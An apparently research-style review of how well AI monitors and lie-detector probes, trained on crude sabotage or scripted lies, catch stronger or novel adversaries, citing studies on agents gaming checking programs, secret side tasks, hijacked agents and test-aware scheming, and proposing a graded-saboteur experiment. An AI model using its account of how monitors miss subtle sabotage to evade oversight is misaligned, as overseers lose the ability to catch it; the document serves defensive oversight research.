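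Sycophancy and padding are both ways of pleasing a judge of text, so the detectors may have learned something real that the two faults have in common. The faults may also share a surface sign, such as length, if sycophantic answers tend to be long. The company's monitor, if trained on examples of deleted tests, may not recognise a backdoor, because the two may differ as much as sycophancy and code gaming do.

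Beigi and colleagues also checked whether their method for choosing bad examples had created a shortcut. The method relied partly on a geometric measure of how well an answer's internal representation matched the usual difference between preferred and rejected answers. They built a test in which this measure pointed the wrong way, much like the adversary with the reversed sign. A detector that used only the measure fell from 0.64 to 0.43, and one trained on examples chosen by the measure alone fell from 0.70 to 0.57. The full detector, trained on examples also chosen for suspiciously high rewards, fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. Any rule for picking bad examples can become a surface sign, but adding a second, unrelated rule greatly reduced the problem here.

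### Scripted and spontaneous lies

The clearest evidence about surface signs comes from lie detectors called probes, which use a language model's internal activations instead of its text. Most are linear, so they calculate a weighted sum much like the two-feature monitor. Researchers usually train them on scripted lies because spontaneous lies are hard to collect and label. They either instruct the model to lie or write the lie into its reply. Scripted lies aren't always weak examples, but they are often blatant, and an instruction to lie is a surface sign.

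von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier work on cases where a suspected surface sign pointed the wrong way. In one test, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule, while the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly took obedience for honesty. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. The probe with the largest training set, almost 130,000 answers, scored 0.03, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

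They then trained a new probe on simple factual statements and on questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. Obeying those instructions meant lying, so the probe could not rely on obedience. It scored 1.00 on the test with brackets and 0.98 on a separate test, which placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. A similar probe trained without those questions scored 0.11 and 0.89 on the same two tests.

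Changing the training data clearly worked, at least for the surface signs the researchers had thought of, but there are probably others. On the newer Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was almost perfect on all three tests of known surface signs but scored only 0.17 on the test with characters.

Al Zami and colleagues found a surface sign in the wording of lies. They had models play honest and deceptive roles, and used the differences between average activations in the two roles as lie detectors. They tested these on models that denied knowing the answers to dangerous questions. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of this kind, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUROC of 0.92. When they compared only lies and honest replies that used exactly the same sentence, the role-play detectors did no better on Llama than randomly chosen directions.

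A second detector was trained on questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the detector could have learned other differences between the questions.

Two comparisons of instructed and spontaneous lies found different drops in performance when a probe is trained on one kind and tested on the other. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave it a motive to lie. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. If spontaneous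 lies are harder to detect, supporters of training only on the strongest examples would expect this asymmetry.

The loss was larger when Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. The probes trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. These results come from one model, and an AI judge labelled the spontaneous lies.

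Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger drop. Their detectors ranked the lie as more suspicious than the truthful answer in 90% to 100% of pairs when a prompt had asked for the lie, but in only 53% to 72% when the model had lied spontaneously. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter one.

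The researchers caution that the missed lies were subtle and that some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answers. In one pair, both answers admitted that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09. Part of the drop may therefore come from answers that were questionably labeled as lies.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that scripted examples can teach something general, in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and made 76% of them by adding scripted follow-up questions to existing data. An assistant might lie and then admit it, or tell the truth and then deny having done so. The same "yes" or "no" could therefore be honest or dishonest. They used equal numbers of honest and dishonest transcripts and controlled for length. Other models wrote nearly all the text.

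Probes trained on this collection transferred well to coding agents that secretly pursued a side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Performance was still improving at about 153,000 transcripts. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which differences in wording can't explain.

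This does not show that the probes would catch an agent that sabotages its work without being told to. The researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the side task, and the probes may have detected traces of that instruction in the activations. The text monitors had no access to the agents' system prompts. The collection also wasn't graded by skill, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison of crude and expert lies.

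Pooling doesn't always work this well. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding that a probe trained on several settings together did about as well as the best probe trained on one. The two-feature example suggests why the results might differ. Surface signs usually point the same way in weaker and stronger versions of the same adversary, so pooling those versions only dilutes the signs. If a sign goes with lying in one source and with honesty in another, the two associations can cancel, so that using the sign no longer improves the monitor's accuracy in training. A team with few examples of expert sabotage may therefore gain more from crude sabotage of many unrelated kinds, matched with honest work that looks just as suspicious, than from additional examples of the same crude kind.

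The company can check whether its monitor relies on surface signs before it has a stronger adversary to test against. It can take crude sabotage that the monitor catches, remove the suspicious names and comments without changing the fault, and measure how far the scores fall. It can also add the same names and comments to honest transcripts and measure how far the scores rise. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a similar check on training prompts, with 34 pairs that vary only the phrasing of the instruction to be honest or dishonest.

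## Whether monitors hold against policies stronger than any in training

A company trains its monitor on today's agents and then uses it on later ones. The next agent may hide familiar faults more skilfully, so the monitor has to look for the same faults but finds them harder to detect. Or it may misbehave in a way no earlier agent did, and then the monitor's record on earlier agents is a poor guide to how well it will do. Training on adversaries from weak to strong makes most sense in the first case, because a trend across levels of strength is useful only if the next adversary continues it. In the second case, the company has to collect examples from the new agent or rely on the monitor's general knowledge of sabotage.

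Researchers can't test a monitor on agents that don't exist yet, so they either keep their strongest adversary out of training and test the monitor on it, or train on what existed before a chosen date and test on what came later. Most of these tests come from fields other than AI oversight.

### Repairs by a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues report the most encouraging result. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model, attacked the checking programs for 102 command-line tasks and could read their source code while doing so. Whenever an attack succeeded, Luna repaired the program and then attacked the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. A repair counted only if it passed a review, known honest solutions still earned full marks and a new honest attempt succeeded. Three stronger models then attacked the final programs. Claude Opus 5 had these success rates per attempt:

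| State of the checking programs | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the source code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated from the agent | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated, 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Isolated, 5 rounds of repair | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Isolated, 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Isolated, one-off repair | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
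| Isolated, one-off repair without the safeguards | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

About two thirds of the improvement against attacks without hints came from isolation, which means running each check in a separate environment that the agent can't alter. Isolation used no examples of attacks. Against an attacker with the source code, isolation did little, and most of the improvement came from the repairs.

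Repeated repair worked better than one-off repair, in which Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated program and then repaired it once. When Opus had the source code, its success rate was 83.3% after one-off repair and 63.1% after repeated repair. Dropping the safeguards for honest solutions lowered Opus's success rate after one-off repair to 72.5%, but many more honest attempts then failed. The first two rounds of repeated repair lowered the success rate more than the other thirteen did, although it was still falling at the end.

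Luna's access to the source code was essential. When Luna had to attack without it, Opus, which had the code, later succeeded in 91.2% of attempts. A company could likewise show its weak saboteur the monitor's prompt and scores.

The analogy with monitors is limited because Luna was repairing test programs. A good repair stops an exploit from working for any attacker, however skilled, but training a monitor on one act of sabotage only raises its scores for similar acts. Even with test programs, Opus succeeded in most attempts when it could read the code.

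### Detectors and newer generators

Detectors of machine-generated text and images are trained models, as monitors are, and the generators whose output they classify have improved steadily for years. But unlike the adversaries a monitor is meant to catch, most generators aren't designed to avoid detection. Human writing and real photographs also don't change when a new generator appears, whereas a new agent's honest work will differ from the old agent's, as will its sabotage.

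Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a separate detector on text from each of 13 language models and tested it on text from the others. In several model families, a detector trained on a medium-sized model's text detected a larger model's text nearly as well as a detector trained on the larger model. On news articles, the detector trained on GPT-3 was 3.6 percentage points less accurate on GPT-4's text than the detector trained on GPT-4. The detector trained on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was 1.1 points more accurate on the 13-billion-parameter version's text than the detector trained on that version.

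Training on the larger model and testing on the smaller one gave worse results in all four pairs the researchers compared. They suspect that smaller models leave similar traces to larger ones but a wider range of them. The finding is encouraging for training on weak adversaries, and it resembles the malware result in which training on small alterations protected against larger ones.

They then trained a detector on text from all 13 models, and it correctly classified 88.2% of GPT-4's news articles and the matching human ones. When they left out the larger model from each of four families, including GPT-4, accuracy fell only to 85.9%. But when they left out both GPT-4 and its close relative GPT-3, accuracy fell to 42.7%, which is worse than guessing, even though the other 11 models were still in the training data.

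In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) took 14 image generators released between June 2020 and March 2023 and added them to a detector's training data in order of release. At each step, they tested the detector on the generators still to come. Once the training data included five generators, the detector's AUROC on the next release was usually 0.98 or higher.

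Yet the detector could rank images almost perfectly and still miss most of the fakes, because their scores fell below its threshold. Before training on any images from GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, it had an AUROC of 1 on them but flagged only 15%. It also missed many images from Adobe Firefly, the last generator in the series, even after training on all the others.

A team can fix part of this problem by lowering the threshold until the detector flags, say, 1% of real photographs, which doesn't require any images from the new generator. If the detector scored every fake above every real photograph, it would then catch every fake. A company can reset its monitor's threshold in the same way, but it needs transcripts from the new agent that it is sure are honest.

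Image detectors still perform fairly well on new generators on average. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.961 for its detector across 33 generators, and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. Two rival detectors trained on the same data both scored about 0.915 across all 33, but 0.888 and 0.856 on the newer 14. These are averages, so a detector could still fail completely on one generator.

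### Text detection in 2026

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) show how sudden such failures can be in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. In their main experiments, they trained every detector on the same 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, varying only the source of the rewrites. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

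A detector trained on rewrites by the model version it was judging caught a median of 99.9% of them. When trained only on the same company's earlier versions, it caught a median of 95.4%, and at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions tested. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. Muse-Glimmer is the first model with downloadable weights in a new family from Meta, and the catch rate for the version just before it was above 99%.

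Nakajima and Mizuno traced much of this to vocabulary. They compared how often two versions used each word, with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For word frequencies P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for versions with no words in common. The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had moved furthest from their predecessors. A company could make the same comparison between its old and new agents' transcripts before it has a single confirmed case of sabotage, although an agent could also change how it sabotages without changing its vocabulary.

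More variety in the older training data did not help detectors catch GPT-5's rewrites. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three companies caught 26.7% of them, almost exactly the same share as one trained only on OpenAI's. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions did poorly on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites.

A detector trained on all 23 versions had a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed under 3% of them. Muse-Glimmer's small share of the mixture, about 138 of the 3,164 training rewrites, may explain the gap, although a detector trained on every available rewrite still missed 38% and its results varied more between runs. A team that adds its newest agent to a large mixture may have to give that agent's examples extra weight.

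None of these versions was trying to evade detection, and newer versions were not always harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but only 6.5% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, although it was among the hardest for another detector. A trend across grades for one overseer may therefore not hold for another.

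Prompted models have had steadier results. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, asked 15 general-purpose models whether each of 16,000 texts was written by a human or a machine. The eight detectors from 2026 missed 6–7% of the text by older models and 13.4% of the text by 2026 models, and wrongly flagged 3.6% of human texts. The detectors from 2024–25 missed 40% of the older text and 48% of the newest, and wrongly flagged 36.5% of human texts. Newer text was harder for both groups to detect, but the detectors improved by much more than the difficulty increased. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 99.2% accurate on average.

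An older method gave the opposite result on detector size. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, used a language model to compare a text's probability with that of slightly altered versions. A model with 125 million parameters detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.81, while one with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.58. The method doesn't ask the model for a judgement, so the result has little bearing on today's prompted monitors.

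Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that disguising machine-written text can make a single document indistinguishable from human writing, but that detection recovers when a detector judges many documents from the same source together. A company could similarly pool a monitor's suspicion scores across many transcripts from one agent. This would help against an agent that misbehaves often, but not against one that does serious damage once.

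### More skill or new methods

*REPLICANT*, a study of Android malware by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), separates an attacker's skill from the methods available to it. Each attacker had a fixed set of changes it could make to a malicious app without affecting what the app does, and its skill lay in choosing among them. One attacker learned a strategy by reinforcement learning, and a simpler one picked whatever change looked best at each step. The researchers used each attacker in turn to harden seven detectors over 15 rounds, then tested the detectors against both.

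The learned attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time against detectors hardened against it, and the simpler attacker, which was not part of those detectors' training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened against the simpler attacker, that attacker succeeded 35.6% of the time and the learned one 62.4%. These figures favour training on the stronger adversary. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the simpler attacker reused the same few changes while the learned one tried many during its own training.

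They then repeated the hardening with only half of the possible changes. The learned attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time when it could use the full set. The detectors could therefore handle a different strategy built from familiar changes, but not unfamiliar changes. For detectors hardened against the simpler attacker, the learned attacker's success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

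Ordinary updates can also undo hardening. Apps change over time, so the researchers updated the detectors every month for three years with 400 newly labelled apps. These updates raised the learned attacker's average success against the hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%, even though the attacker stayed fixed. Adding adversarial examples to every update kept its success at 0.6% and left the detectors about as accurate on ordinary apps. A company that updates its monitor with a new agent's everyday transcripts should therefore include sabotage examples each time.

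### New adversaries in Go

The board game Go provides the clearest case of a defence that worked against every known adversary but failed against a new one. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human, but in earlier work an adversary learned a simple strategy that nearly always beat it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network.

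The nine rounds are the closest match to retraining a monitor. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary, and data from earlier rounds stayed in the training set. With a moderate amount of computation per move, the final version beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into KataGo and won 81% of its games against the final version.

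Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. Human players see little difference between them and find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to the next. So whether a new adversary is "different in kind" depends on what the overseer has learned. The company's monitor could give very different scores to two acts of sabotage that look alike to its engineers.

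The adversaries' general skill was also a poor guide to how dangerous they were, because their strategy would be weak against an ordinary opponent. A company that grades its saboteurs by capability might have put these adversaries in the lowest grade.

The comparison with Go somewhat overstates the threat to monitors, because the Go adversaries trained against a frozen copy of the program and could query its network as often as they liked. A policy that learns from a reward model's scores has a similar advantage, but an agent that never sees its monitor's scores does not. The new adversary also became less effective when KataGo spent more computation on each move, though the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at the highest setting tested.

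A policy that recognises when it is being tested would also differ in kind from the policies used in training. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify misbehaviour that depends on whether a reviewer is present, including in environments not used in training.

### Language models as overseers

Tests of language models as overseers mostly vary either the policy's ability or the setting. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), verifiers judged solutions from generators of different strengths and rejected far fewer of the wrong ones when the generator was stronger. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a case where the verifier had no access to reference answers and its rejection rate for wrong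 answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger.

Sceptics of training on weak examples would predict this pattern, since the surface signs of mistakes disappear as generators become more able. But the verifiers in *Variation in Verification* also accepted more of the correct solutions from strong generators. Some of the decline may therefore come from a general leniency towards well-organised answers, which a stricter threshold could offset. Catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would show how much of the decline this leniency explains. The generators were also not trying to hide their mistakes, and an adversary that did could escape detection more often.

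A trained detector can fail just because the setting changes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several small detectors to catch agents that follow instructions planted in the material they read. They trained the detectors on synthetic transcripts from one benchmark and tested them on recorded runs from another. All had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance, although one reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark. A prompted language model that had trained on neither benchmark scored 0.930, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, about nine in ten of its alerts would still be false. The second benchmark differed in its tools, agents, attacks and labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes made the trained detectors fail.

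Two other results suggest that monitors generalise better to new settings than to new kinds of misbehaviour. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that improvements made on synthetic transcripts of scheming generally carried over to more realistic ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned monitors on some categories of misbehaviour and tested them on others. Performance rose sharply on the training categories but stayed weak or declined on the others. This fits the malware results, where new methods hurt monitor performance more than a new strategy did.

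### An experiment with a held-out top grade

No published study appears to have trained a language-model monitor on different mixes of adversary grades and then tested it on a stronger grade kept out of training. The company could run such an experiment with the sources of sabotage it already has. It would need at least four grades:

1. A small model makes one attempt at each act of sabotage.
2. A large model makes one attempt.
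3. The large model revises its sabotage several times in response to a panel of AI judges.
4. A model trains to deceive the same panel. This grade is only for testing.

The panel must stay fixed and must not include the monitor under test, so that the grades stay the same throughout. Hidden tests would confirm that each fault is real. The company would then train the same pretrained model in five ways, each time with 9,000 bad examples, 9,000 good ones and the same number of training steps:

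| Recipe | Bad examples |
|---|---|
| Strongest only | 9,000 from grade 3 |
| Graded mixture | 3,000 each from grades 1, 2 and 3, shuffled |
| Curriculum | The same examples as the mixture, from grade 1 to grade 3 |
| Retraining in rounds | 3,000 in each of three rounds, with saboteurs that see the latest monitor's scores |
| No adversary examples | 9,000 from neighbouring tasks, such as requests for help with cyberattacks |

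Grade 4 should come in two versions. In one, the saboteur may use only the kinds of fault found in grades 1 to 3, so it differs from the earlier saboteurs only in skill. In the other, it may also use kinds that appear in no training example. McFadden's experiments suggest that the gap between the two could be large. A smaller third set could reverse a superficial cue, for example by making sabotaged code tidier than honest code.

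For each monitor, the company would set the threshold on honest transcripts from agents about as capable as the grade 4 saboteur and measure the catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could then compare the result with what the lower grades predict. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of new sabotage from grade 1, 90% from grade 2 and 80% from grade 3. Percentages can't follow a straight line for long, because they would eventually pass 0 or 100, so it makes more sense to use the log-odds,

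ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the catch rate. The three log-odds are 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39, a drop of about 0.78 per grade. The best straight line through them reaches 0.62 at grade 4, which is a catch rate of 65%. This line would be correct if every grade lowered the suspicion scores of bad outputs by the same amount and the scores followed a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal.

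The prediction is rough. With 680 test examples per grade, sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 72%. The choice of scale matters nearly as much. A straight line through the untransformed catch rates predicts 73%, while a miss rate that keeps doubling (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%) predicts 60%. A measured catch rate of 62% would therefore be consistent with grade 4 continuing the trend, while 20% would clearly contradict it. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors fell from more than 99% to 3.8% in one release, which no reasonable line through the earlier results would have predicted.

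Comparing the recipes takes more data than spotting a collapse. To tell catch rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is, each monitor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test examples. For 90% and 85%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. Five recipes make ten pairs, and allowing for that many comparisons raises the number to about 1,160. Testing every monitor on the same examples can reduce it. If two monitors disagree on only 10% of the examples, about 310 are enough for a single comparison. But the examples have to be independent, and 680 variations on ten ideas for sabotage would be worth far fewer.

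Chance also affects training. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiments, the pooled detector's miss rate on Muse-Glimmer had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points across ten random splits of the data, so two runs of the same recipe would often differ by five points. The company would have to train each monitor several times, which at this size is probably cheaper than producing the expert sabotage.

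The honest transcripts set a limit too. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, its true false-alarm rate r could still be as high as the value at which such luck has a probability of 5%:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.1%.

At 100,000 honest transcripts a day, that would mean up to 100 false alarms a day. A threshold meant to flag 1% of transcripts would be based on the 30 highest scores among the 3,000, and the true rate would probably be between 0.6% and 1.4%. A 0.1% threshold would be based on only three scores, so the company would need tens of thousands of honest transcripts to set it reliably.

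The two versions of grade 4 would help the company choose between the recipes. If the mixture or the curriculum does best against more skilful versions of familiar faults, the company has a reason to keep buying weak examples. If all the monitors trained on sabotage fail on new kinds of fault but the one trained on neighbouring tasks still works, general knowledge helps more than any choice of grades. If that monitor fails too, the company will have to test each new agent and retrain the monitor before deploying the agent.
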